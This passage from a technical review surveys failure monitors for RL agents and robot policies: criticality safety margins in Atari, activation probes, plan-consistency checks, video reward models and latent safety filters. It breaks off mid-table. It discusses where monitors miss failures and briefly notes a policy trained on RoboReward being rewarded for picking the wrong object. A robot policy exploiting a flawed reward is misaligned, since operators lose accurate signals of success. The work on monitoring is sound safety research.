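The researchers ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and sampled one step per episode. At that step, they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half of the steps at random. Because the proxy is low at most steps, they chose the other half to spread out the proxy values.

They smoothed these samples to estimate the distribution of true criticality at each proxy value, and took the 95th percentile as an upper bound. They raised the bound where necessary so that it never falls as the proxy rises. The safety margin is the largest tested n for which the bound stays within a chosen loss (the tolerance) at that n and every smaller tested n.

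The following table uses invented numbers. The middle columns give the 95th percentile of true criticality.

| Proxy | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | Margin, tolerance 0.5 | Margin, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 2 |

The agent with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.03 has a proxy of 3. If its operator accepts a loss of 1, the margin is 4, because the bound is below 1 for four random actions (0.7) and above 1 for eight (1.2). The real limit may be five, six or seven, but nobody tested those numbers of actions.

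The 95% refers to situations, not individual runs. True criticality is an average over runs, so a state where random actions lose 5 points in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest has a criticality of 0.5. It would count as within a tolerance of 1, even though one run in ten loses five times the tolerance.

### How a weak proxy can still be useful

The proxy was only loosely related to true criticality. In Pong, for example, the A3C agent's proxy seemed to understate the danger at values between 4 and 8. The margins can still be valid because the bound accounts for the proxy's errors. If some states with a low proxy value are dangerous, they raise the 95th percentile of true criticality at that value, which shrinks the margin.

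The drawback is needless caution. Suppose a proxy contains no information, and a mistake costs 3 in 10% of a game's states and nothing in the rest. The 95th percentile of the cost is then 3 at every proxy value. With a tolerance of 1, the margin is always 0, so an operator who follows it will worry even in the 90% of states where a mistake is harmless.

If only 4% of states are dangerous, the problem is reversed. The 95th percentile is 0, so every state gets the largest margin, including the dangerous ones, yet the bound is still correct 96% of the time. A 95% bound can therefore miss rare dangers altogether unless the proxy separates them from ordinary states. Grushin and colleagues leave stricter confidence levels to future work.

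### Pong and Beamrider

The researchers trained an APE-X agent and an A3C agent for each of two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. The Pong agents were nearly perfect, winning by 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. In Beamrider, where the player's ship shoots at enemy ships, the agents reached an intermediate score of about 7,000 points.

A single random action usually did little harm to the A3C agent in Beamrider unless its proxy was above 5, but sixteen did noticeable harm even at a proxy of 1. In Pong, sixteen random actions could do more harm to the APE-X agent than 32, because they sometimes disrupted its play so much that it lost a second point after the random actions had ended.

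To check the 95% bound, the researchers computed it from 800 of the samples, after removing the 5% with the highest proxy values, and tested it on the other 200. Across the 24 combinations of game, agent and n, the bound held for 93% to 100% of the test samples, and for at least 95% in 18 combinations. This is good agreement for a bound without the formal guarantee of conformal calibration. However, no samples came from the last 32 steps of an episode, so the check provides little evidence about the moments just before a game is lost.

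A separate test on 100 Beamrider episodes per agent looked at exactly those moments. The table gives the average safety margins.

| Tolerance | Agent | All steps | 4 steps before death | 2 steps before | 1 step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | APE-X | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | A3C | 3.09 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 | APE-X | 4.72 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | A3C | 9.20 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 |

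The A3C agent's margins were already well below average four steps before death, while the APE-X agent's were about normal at that point and fell only in the last two steps.

Some of these averages have a standard deviation of zero. Two steps before death, for example, the A3C agent had the same margin in all 100 episodes. This may be because the ship had already been hit and the screen showed the same explosion each time. If so, part of the fall in the margins would have come too late to warn of the loss.

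The margins fall just before an agent destroys itself, even though true criticality should be low at that point. If the policy is about to steer the ship into an enemy, random actions will hardly make things worse and may even prevent the collision. Grushin and colleagues suggest that the proxy is high anyway because the agent learned its scores from similar situations in which the choice of action did matter. If so, the warning works because the proxy differs from true criticality.

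### Watching 5% of the decisions

In Beamrider, 47% of the A3C agent's deaths came right after a step whose proxy value was in the top 5%, compared with 22% for the APE-X agent. Both figures would be about 5% if the proxy were unrelated to death. A higher proxy value means a smaller safety margin, so Grushin and colleagues describe the A3C result as 47% of losses falling within the lowest 5% of safety margins. They conclude that supervising 5% of decisions "could potentially prevent roughly half of an agent's errors".

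For a person who can watch only some decisions, this is much better than watching at random, but it still leaves a lot to watch. If an episode lasts 2,000 steps, the top 5% is 100 steps, and on average fewer than one of these is the step before the death. The person would also miss the other half of the deaths.

The experiment counted deaths that had a warning at the last step before them. Nobody intervened in these games, so it did not measure how many deaths a person could have prevented. An Atari agent typically makes about 15 decisions per second, so a person could not react to a warning one step before death, and it may already have been too late to save the ship. Even with enough time, the person would need to know a better action. A test of prevention would have to let people respond to the warnings and compare the losses with those in similar games played without help.

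Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, ran an experiment of this kind with a walking robot that explored an outdoor area. The robot navigated with conventional planning software, and a separate policy trained by reinforcement learning on recorded missions decided when to call its operator. The policy learned to call when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and the operator's help was likely to make a difference. Twenty people each supervised three ten-minute missions while also checking the robot's object detections.

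| Result | No alerts | Simple alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The simple alerts sounded when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. The learned alerts interrupted people less and led to better results. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help from a simulated operator, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with the operator's help. The Beamrider study did not make this comparison. But a stuck robot can wait for help, so these results do not show that a person could rescue an agent seconds before a crash.

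High criticality alone is a poor reason to call someone, because it doesn't measure what the person can change. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), which studies agents with a limited budget for help, similarly argues that estimates of success don't capture how help will affect what happens next.

### Random actions and real mistakes

Criticality measures how much reward an agent would lose by making a mistake, but not how likely the mistake is. Suppose a mistake in one state would lose 10 units of reward and the agent makes one there once in 1,000 visits, while a mistake in another state would lose 2 units and the agent makes one on every fifth visit. The expected losses per visit are 0.01 and 0.4, so the second state deserves far more attention, but criticality ranks the first higher. An operator would also need an estimate of the agent's error rate. Like the value function,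 criticality also leaves out damage that doesn't affect the reward.

Random actions also differ from an agent's own errors. A paddle that moves at random may stay near the ball, while an agent that has misjudged the ball moves steadily the wrong way. In other situations, random actions are much worse than anything the agent would do. Grushin and colleagues chose random actions because a policy may not detect its own failings. The resulting margin is a number of random actions, so it should not be read as the number of real mistakes an agent can safely make.

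Later work has tried to model errors that agents are more likely to make. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies trained by imitation. They trained an adversary to cause failures by making small changes to a robot's movements. They defined a state's criticality as how much the worst small change would raise the risk of failure. When a robot reached for a hammer, criticality peaked just before the grasp, where a slight misalignment would make the robot drop it. Two measures based on how much Q-values vary between actions peaked later, during contact, and missed the alignment step.

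Ciftci and colleagues then retrained the policies with more weight on critical states. Average success on four simulated tasks was 61.5% with their measure, 49.2% with the variance of the Q-values and 46.0% with the gap between the best and average Q-value. Weighting all states equally gave 48.5%. This experiment compared the measures only for training, so comparing them as live warnings would need a separate test.

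Changing the definition of criticality can reverse how the proxy relates to it. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to search the web by reinforcement learning, and defined criticality as the spread of outcomes when the agent redraws its action from its policy. Of 294 states, more than half had almost no effect on the outcome, and about 10% had a large effect. Critical states tended to be those where the agent was undecided between several actions, whereas the A3C proxy is high when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. If an agent beside a cliff is certain of its next step, its state has zero criticality under the *CARL* definition, because redrawing gives the same action, but high criticality under the definition of Grushin and colleagues.

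Developers therefore need to check a proxy against replays for each kind of agent. *DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for π0.5, using disagreement between its sampled actions as the proxy. The team replayed 500 saved states from a simulated kitchen and measured how much the best sampled action improved the chance of success over the average one. This improvement had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the proxy, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so this proxy is also informative but noisy.

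### The need for a replayable simulator

The method of Grushin and colleagues normally requires a simulator that can save and reload a situation. If the simulator can't do this but the game always responds to the same actions in the same way, the researcher can instead repeat the episode from the start up to the chosen step. If the game is random but allows saving, the researcher must also average several runs of normal play. If the environment is random and does not allow saving, as with most physical robots, the method cannot estimate true criticality.

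Collecting the samples for the four agents took about a week on one desktop computer with a graphics card. Each table is specific to one agent, so a developer would have to repeat the work after retraining. For a robot, the developer could build the table in simulation, but Grushin and colleagues have not tested whether the margins remain accurate in the real world.

Ciftci and colleagues avoid replays by training their adversary on ordinary attempts. On a real robot arm, it needed 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The adversary tried to make the robot fail during these attempts, which is acceptable with cubes and tape but not where a failure could injure someone.

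## Monitoring a robot's progress from inside and outside its policy

Most recent work on monitoring robot arms concerns VLAs that learned mainly by imitation. These policies have no critic to monitor, so researchers look for other signs of failure. Some use the policy's activations, while others add a separate model that checks the planned movements or the camera images. Nobody seems to have published a test of one of these monitors on the same VLA before and after reinforcement learning.

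### A linear probe for progress

A recording of a successful run supplies its own progress labels. Bhardwaj and colleagues give step t of a successful run of length T the label

ζ = 1 − t/T,

which is the share of the run still to come. It falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and nobody has to mark anything by hand. The researchers pass the recordings through the VLA and average the activations at one layer over all tokens, the pieces into which the model divides its images and text. They then fit a linear probe that predicts ζ from the result.

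While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate ζ̂ with the value expected in an average successful run of length μ:

s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ).

The alarm goes off when s exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and successful runs last 200 steps on average. At step 120, an average run has 40% left. If the probe estimates that 65% is left, s is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25 and the alarm goes off. If it estimates 25%, s is −0.15 and the alarm stays off, because the method does not flag robots that are ahead of schedule.

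A lag takes time to build up. If the robot is exactly on schedule when it gets stuck at step 120, the probe's estimate may stay at 0.4 while the expected value falls by 0.005 per step. The score then takes another 40 steps to reach the threshold. An accident that sends the task back to an earlier stage can raise the score faster.

Slow successes can also cause false alarms. Even with a perfect probe, a successful run of 250 steps would trigger one, because s would reach 0.25 at the end. A developer who moves the monitor to a new task therefore needs to know how long that task usually takes, even if the probe needs no retraining.

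### Results in simulation

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on π0.5 in six simulated tabletop tasks. They fitted it to 300 successful runs and tested it on 600 others, half of which failed. They marked by hand when each failed run went wrong so they could score the probe on single steps as well as whole runs.

The comparison included two other monitors that learn only from successful runs, FAIL-Detect and FIPER. According to *VLA-Scope* (2026), a later failure predictor, FAIL-Detect treats failure as a departure from the data seen in successful runs, while FIPER combines the novelty of the robot's observations with the spread of its possible actions. The logpZO version of FAIL-Detect uses a network to model which activations are normal. The comparison also included *SAFE*, which learns from failed runs too, and the video model Robometer. The table gives AUROCs and the computing time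 per reading.

| Monitor | Learns from failed runs | Whole runs | Single steps | Single steps, new tasks | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| *SAFE*, simple version | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.12 |
| *SAFE*, recurrent version | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.803 | 0.18 |
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.17 |
| FIPER, novelty | No | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.557 | 0.25 |
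| FIPER, spread of actions | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 1.1 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | 550 |

On single steps, the probe did worse than *SAFE*, and also worse than logpZO and FIPER's novelty score, which, like the probe, need no failed runs. The probe likely did worse because a robot is not yet behind schedule just after a mistake.

The probe did better than the novelty scores on new tasks. The researchers trained each monitor on three tasks and tested it on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations. The probe's performance hardly changed, but the novelty scores fell almost to chance, since everything about a new task is unfamiliar whether or not the robot is failing.

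The whole-run figure of 0.909 is harder to interpret because it uses the highest value of s in each run, and s rises with time whatever the probe outputs. If the probe always gave 0.5, the highest score would depend only on the run's length, and failed runs often last until the time limit. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that elapsed time alone flagged every failure on another set of simulated tasks, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. They therefore scored runs only up to the length of the shortest one, and *Tri-Info* (2026), another failure predictor, shortens runs in a similar way. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include elapsed time as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.909 comes from run length.

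To test whether the signal depends on the policy having learned to act, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, which learned from images and text but not robot actions. That probe had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in this test. Learning to act seems to make the activations more informative, but most of the probe's ability to separate good runs from bad ones doesn't depend on it.

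### Six tasks on a real arm

The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 for six tasks on a real robot arm and recorded 20 runs of each, half of them failures. The table gives the AUROC for single steps. The "held out" column shows the probe's result when its training data excluded the task. The bottom row is the plain mean of the six scores above it.

| Task | Probe | Probe, held out | FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | *SAFE*, simple | Robometer, fine-tuned |
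|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Take one spoon without pushing another off the plate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Move an open bag of sweets | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Pour coffee beans into a bowl | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
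| Mean | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The paper reports different averages across the six tasks, 0.78 for the probe and 0.69 for logpZO, which would put the probe ahead. These averages do not match the task scores and may come from another calculation, such as pooling the steps of all tasks.

Whether the probe or logpZO is the better monitor depends on the pouring task. The probe scored 0.26 on that task, far below chance, when its training data included the task, and 0.84 when it didn't. More relevant data should not make a monitor so much worse, and with only 20 runs, neither score is very reliable. On the other five tasks, the probe averages 0.81 and logpZO averages 0.76.

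The two bag tasks and the pouring task matter most for safety, because failing them means spilling something. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that beans can spill by chance during normal movements, and that a spill covers too little of the image to change the activations much. A progress monitor may also miss such accidents because the robot can keep pouring on schedule while beans land on the table. The probe did well with the bag of sweets, though, so some kinds of spill do affect its estimate.

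### What failed runs add

*SAFE* reads features from the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns them into movements. The paper plots these features for π0-FAST, a relative of π0, and finds that failing runs from different tasks moved into the same region, which it calls the "failure zone". In one run, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

The simpler version of *SAFE* uses a small network to give each step a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the numbers. Training raises these numbers in failed runs and lowers them in successful ones. Four steps with 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 give a score of 1.6. This sum can never fall, so it cannot show that the robot has recovered. The recurrent version outputs a single score between 0 and 1, which can fall. Both versions compare the score with a threshold that changes during the run, so a score of 1.6 might exceed the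 threshold after four steps but not after forty.

*SAFE* reports tests on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. On new tasks, the simple version of its monitor averaged an AUROC of 0.780. The best alternative, which measured how close the features were to stored examples of success and failure, averaged 0.739. On familiar tasks, the recurrent version was only slightly better than the same alternative, at 0.823 compared with 0.813. Training a network on the labels therefore helped mainly with new tasks.

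The alternative in that test also used failed runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues better measure what such runs add, because they gave *SAFE* the same 300 successful runs as the probe, plus 300 failed ones. The table below shows the share of simulated failures each monitor had caught by a given point, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the average point of the first alarm.

| Monitor | Halfway | Three-quarters | End | First alarm |
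|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| *SAFE*, simple | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| *SAFE*, recurrent | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

When trained on failed runs, the simple version of *SAFE* eventually caught more failures than the probe, but caught them later. The recurrent version caught more failures and caught them earlier, which suggests that memory of previous steps helps with timing. On the real arm, training on failed runs had no visible benefit, since both versions of *SAFE* averaged below 0.6.

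A monitor's performance also depends on how researchers use the failed runs. *SAFE* copies the run's label to every step. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* improves on this by locating the failure within the run. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe on the part of the run before the failure, which raised early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline at the same false-alarm rate. Their probe also predicts what kind of failure is coming, which could help a robot choose between letting go and trying again.

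A probe can identify the steps before a failure in hindsight and still warn too often when used as an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) partly blocked the robot's view, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, their probe distinguished the steps just before failure from the others with an AUROC of 0.972. On ordinary runs with a clear view, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run. The AUROC was calculated only from steps in failed runs, so it didn't measure how the probe would behave when nothing was wrong.

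### Checking whether successive plans agree

Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a plan covers 16 movements and the robot carries out eight before replanning, the last eight of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. In a normal run, the two plans should roughly match where they overlap.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used this idea in a monitor called Sentinel. Their policies learned by imitation and were diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a movement sequence step by step. They were not VLAs. Comparing just two plans would be misleading, because one may go round an obstacle on the left and the other on the right without anything being wrong. Sentinel therefore draws many plans each time and measures the distance D between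 the two collections where they overlap. It adds the distances up over the run:

η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

The threshold is the level that 95% of successful runs stay below. If it is 1.0 and the first four distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the alarm sounds at the fourth comparison, when their sum reaches 1.1.

This check misses a robot that consistently does the wrong thing. Sentinel therefore also sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, along with the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) argues that this delay is acceptable because erratic movements can knock things over and need a fast response, while the response to a robot that makes no progress can wait. That is reasonable for a stalled robot, but a robot that smoothly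 pours beans beside the bowl is also failing consistently, and its failure should be detected in less than 14 seconds.

The two checks complemented each other in tests. When two simulated robots failed erratically at closing a box, the plan check caught 99% of failures with false alarms in 6% of successful runs, and the video check caught 77% with false alarms in 9%. In tests where most failures were a lack of progress, the plan check caught only 44%. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the plan check caught 8 of 10 failures, the video check caught 9, and the two together caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. The video check needed more than a single image, since GPT-4o reported a failure in every run of the box-closing task, including the successful ones, when given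 only one.

Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen, and do not claim that it predicts them. The plan check also transfers poorly to some VLAs. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, its AUROC on π0.5 was 0.477, no better than chance. *SAFE* reports mixed results for the check on new tasks, with 0.853 on π0-FAST but 0.479 on π0. This may be because π0 sometimes fails by repeating the same unsuccessful movement, so its plans agree with each other while it fails.

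*VLA-FAIL* (2026) adds a second signal, the distance between the policy's last-layer features and those from its fine-tuning data. It can therefore also catch failures in which the plans agree, such as when a robot repeats itself in an unfamiliar situation. It needs no failed runs and no second model. Sentinel's approach of drawing many plans slows down a large policy. *SAFE* reports that drawing ten plans instead of one makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, and the original version of the check drew 256.

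### Models that watch the video

Robometer is a video model with four billion parameters that can monitor a robot without access to its policy. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. In successful recordings, the progress label at step t of T is t/T, so it rises from 0 to 1.

Failed recordings have no such label because their progress can go up and down. The researchers used them in pairs instead, training the model to pick the recording that better carries out the instruction. They also made artificial failures in two ways. They played part of a successful recording backwards and gave it falling progress labels, and they paired recordings with the wrong instruction and labelled their progress as 0. In one example, the trained model's progress estimate rose as a robot carried a marker towards a pen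 holder and dropped sharply when the marker fell.

Without further training, Robometer detected failures on seven tasks with an average F1 score of 0.81. F1 is high only if a monitor catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. A similar model called RoboReward scored 0.74, and the general-purpose model GPT-5 mini scored 0.33. In the simulation of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the released version of Robometer had an AUROC of 0.779 for whole runs, which rose to 0.922 after fine-tuning on successful and failed runs. Robometer's separate output for success was little better than chance as an alarm, with an AUROC of 0.514. That output is trained to be 1 only at the end of a completed task, so it is low for most of any run.

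Robometer takes about 550 ms per reading, roughly 20,000 times as long as the progress probe's 0.026 ms. Its fine-tuned version can still warn earlier. On average, it raised its first alarm after 56% of the run and the probe after 60%. In a 20-second run, that is a lead of 0.8 seconds, which more than covers the half second of computing. Most of the delay in a progress-based monitor comes from waiting for the robot to fall behind. Half a second is a serious delay only when the robot must react at once, such as by tightening its grip on a slipping cup.

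A smaller video model can respond faster if it learns to recognise mistakes directly. In *ValueFormer*, Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) built one for a real kitchen station where π0.5, a policy trained by imitation, makes sandwiches with two arms. The model takes the last eight seconds of camera images and joint positions, and outputs a progress value and the probability that a mistake is under way. In one run, the robot skipped the lettuce after a disturbance, and the mistake probability rose to 1.00 while the progress value barely changed. A progress score may therefore react very little to an error that has just occurred.

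Most of the training frames were labeled by hand. The labels for the other 20% came from moments when an operator took control because something was going wrong. The researchers started each of these labels 1.5 seconds before the takeover to allow for the operator's reaction time. Adding the takeover labels raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.82. The share of mistakes flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds.

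Sa and colleagues point out that this test measures agreement with the operator's decisions. They also found that the model's output lags the true mistake by several seconds, so it may come before the operator's decision but still after the error. Running the model beside the policy also slowed planning. π0.5 normally needed 58.6 ms to plan, but with the monitor on the same machine, one plan in ten took more than 100 ms, about the most that smooth movement allows. Processing the images in batches solved this.

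### Alarms before the point of no return

None of these tests measured how many alarms came while the run could still be saved. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) measured this by running OpenVLA in a simulator on ten household tasks, with 50 starting positions for each. Of the 500 runs, 51.6% succeeded, and the rest failed by reaching the 520-step limit.

Their monitor uses activations from the start of the network, which a sparse autoencoder turns into a more readable form. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each list of activations h with a small number of active features and then rebuilds the list from them:

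a = Top₆₄(ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)),  ĥ = W₂a + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Of the 2,048 features, Top₆₄ keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to something recognisable, such as a gripper approaching a pot. For each time step, Rogers and colleagues fitted a simple classifier that converts the features, averaged over the last 40 steps, into a probability of failure.

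The point of no return in a failed run is the first tested moment from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. To estimate that chance, the researchers restored the simulator to saved moments of the run and let OpenVLA continue four times from each one. OpenVLA normally takes its most probable action, which would repeat the original failure, so they had it draw actions at random according to their probabilities. With four attempts per moment, the 10% threshold means that no attempt succeeds from the point of no return or any later tested moment. Suppose 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0 attempts succeed from steps 200, 220, 240, 260 and 280. The point of no return is step 260, because one attempt from step 240 succeeded. An alarm at step 230 would come 30 steps before that point.

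The table gives the results for 95 runs that the researchers kept out of the classifier's training.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Failures flagged in time | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor flagged just over half of the failures in time and raised a false alarm in a quarter of the successful runs. The 160-step lead applies only to the failures flagged in time. It is almost a third of the maximum run length, so an operator would have plenty of time to step in.

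The point of no return is an estimate. If the true chance of success from some moment is 20%, four attempts will all fail 41% of the time, although the estimate also requires every attempt from later moments to fail. The random actions sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. In one run, the normal policy was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some random attempts shook the arm free, which moved the estimated point later. Attempts that start late can also fail because time runs out, and only 0.2% of those with fewer than 100 steps left succeeded. The estimate describes what OpenVLA could still do, so a person or a better backup policy might save the run after that point.

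A bigger problem is that the monitor may partly be recognising difficult tasks. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy. Ranking the 500 runs only by their task's failure rate, calculated from the published success rates, gives an AUROC of 0.70. The monitor's AUROC was 0.68 in the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the point of no return. Its input comes from the camera images, which clearly show whether the robot is facing moka pots or a book. Much of the early warning could therefore come from identifying the task, which an operator can do without a monitor. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each failure only with successes on the same task. Rogers and colleagues do not report a score calculated this way.

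Every failure was a timeout, so the experiment tests warnings of unfinished tasks, not of harm. Restarting from saved states would also work for testing warnings of harm if the simulator recorded spills or collisions.

### Describing the features behind a warning

Rogers and colleagues also looked for features that an operator could use to see what is going wrong. For each feature, they took the 30 runs in which it was most active and counted the successes. Only one of the 30 runs for feature 480 succeeded, and those runs came from four tasks. When this feature was active, the robot was usually almost motionless near the object it was supposed to pick up. Feature 1578 was active while the robot carried an object towards a basket, and 28 of its 30 runs succeeded.

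Other features look less informative once the task is taken into account. For three of the four features most closely tied to failure, all of the top 30 runs came from the moka pot task. Thirty random runs of that task would contain three or four successes on average, so finding only one success is not remarkable.

The researchers had a vision-language model describe each feature from short clips in which its activity rose sharply. For feature 480 in one task, the model wrote that the arm moves from the stove towards the handle of the moka pot without holding the pot. They then gave a second model only the description and had it guess which new clips the feature was active in. The average AUROC over 12 combinations of feature and task was 0.76. When they swapped in the description of a different feature, the average was still 0.58, because many clips of the same task look alike.

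The quality of the descriptions varied a lot. One description of a book going into the caddy scored 0.97, but the swapped description scored 0.92 on the same clips. The description of feature 850 scored 0.42, worse than guessing. The model that wrote the descriptions classified only two of the 12 patterns as early signs of failure and most of the others as ordinary progress. The researchers regard the features as markers of an outcome, not its causes.

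### When the policy changes

Developers often update a policy after fitting a monitor to it, for example by reinforcement learning. Jadhav and colleagues studied the effect of such updates using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real robot arms. Each task had its own fine-tuned version of the policy, so switching tasks also changed the policy's weights. A monitor fitted to the first task had an AUROC of 0.62 on that task and 0.536 after the switch, hardly better than chance. Both figures come from comparing runs of the same task, cut to the length of the shortest run, which may partly explain why they are so much lower than the figures from simulation.

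The remedy is to keep most of the monitor fixed and refit only its last linear layer after each run, using only whether the run succeeded as the label. Long and short runs carry the same weight, older runs gradually count for less, and a penalty keeps the layer close to its original values until enough new outcomes arrive. This raised the AUROC after the switch to 0.656, compared with 0.613 for starting again from scratch at the switch. Neither is good enough to rely on, but the update takes very little computation.

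These updates did not use reinforcement learning, which may affect a monitor differently. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how such training changes the part of a VLA that generates movements. If most of the change happens there, a probe on the vision-language part, like that of Bhardwaj and colleagues, might hold its accuracy better than *SAFE*, which reads features just before the movements. But the retrained robot will reach new situations and work at a different speed, so the progress probe's average run length would need updating either way.

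A monitor outside the policy does not need access to the policy's activations, but it can miss failures if it also supplied the reward for training. Liang and colleagues used Robometer's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning on top of π0, which raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. With RoboReward, the success rate reached only 55%, because that model often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, and training reinforced the mistake. If RoboReward had then monitored the trained robot, it would have scored those runs as successes. A model that played no part in the robot's training is a safer monitor.

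A value function learned through reinforcement learning can also serve as a monitor. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that learns from its own experience with the help of a value function, and Jadhav and colleagues count that function as a failure predictor. Sa and colleagues point out that its developers use it to improve the policy, and that no operator reads its output while the robot works. Sa and colleagues used their own monitor both to raise alarms and to improve the policy. When they used its scores to weight examples in further training, the robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches instead of 14, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not report how well the alarm worked on the retrained robot.

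## Checking actions in advance with a learned world model

A progress monitor can react only after the robot has begun to fall behind. A monitor with a world model, which predicts the results of an action, can check the action before the robot carries it out. The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues does this using encoded, or "latent", camera images, and replaces actions that would make harm unavoidable.

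### How a latent safety filter works

An encoder turns the camera images and the robot's joint positions into a list of numbers z, the encoded state. The world model takes z and a proposed action and predicts the next encoded state z′. For the arm that lifted a bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues used an existing vision network, DINOv2, as the image encoder and trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 the person spilled the sweets. The recordings of spills are necessary because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict.

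A small classifier then learns the margin ℓ(z) from labelled images, where ℓ(z) is negative for a visible failure. As in the block task, the classifier recognises only harm that has already happened.

The researchers find the states from which a spill is unavoidable by using reinforcement learning inside the world model, which they call its imagination. Each imagined run starts from a recorded image. A backup policy chooses actions, the world model predicts the results, and a critic learns the safety value W defined earlier. The backup policy learns to choose the action that leads to the highest W. Predictions become less accurate as a run gets longer, so in one simulated task the researchers ended each run after 25 steps.

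While the robot works, the filter predicts z′ for each proposed action. If W(z′) is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. On the real arm, the filter ran this check 15 times a second. In theory the threshold should be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 to leave room for errors and delays. The filter does not depend on where the proposed actions come from, so it can also check the actions of a person operating the robot by remote control.

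### The safety Bellman equation

The reachability formula given earlier, applied to encoded states, is called the safety Bellman equation. A negative W means that failure is unavoidable. The sign convention is therefore the opposite of a safety critic's, where a high score means danger. The critic in the filter learns a discounted version, which mixes the formula's result with the current margin:

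W(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ W(z′) }.

The table works through an invented example with three states.

| State of the bag | ℓ | What can happen next | W, no discount | W, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held level | 0.8 | The robot keeps it level or yanks it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
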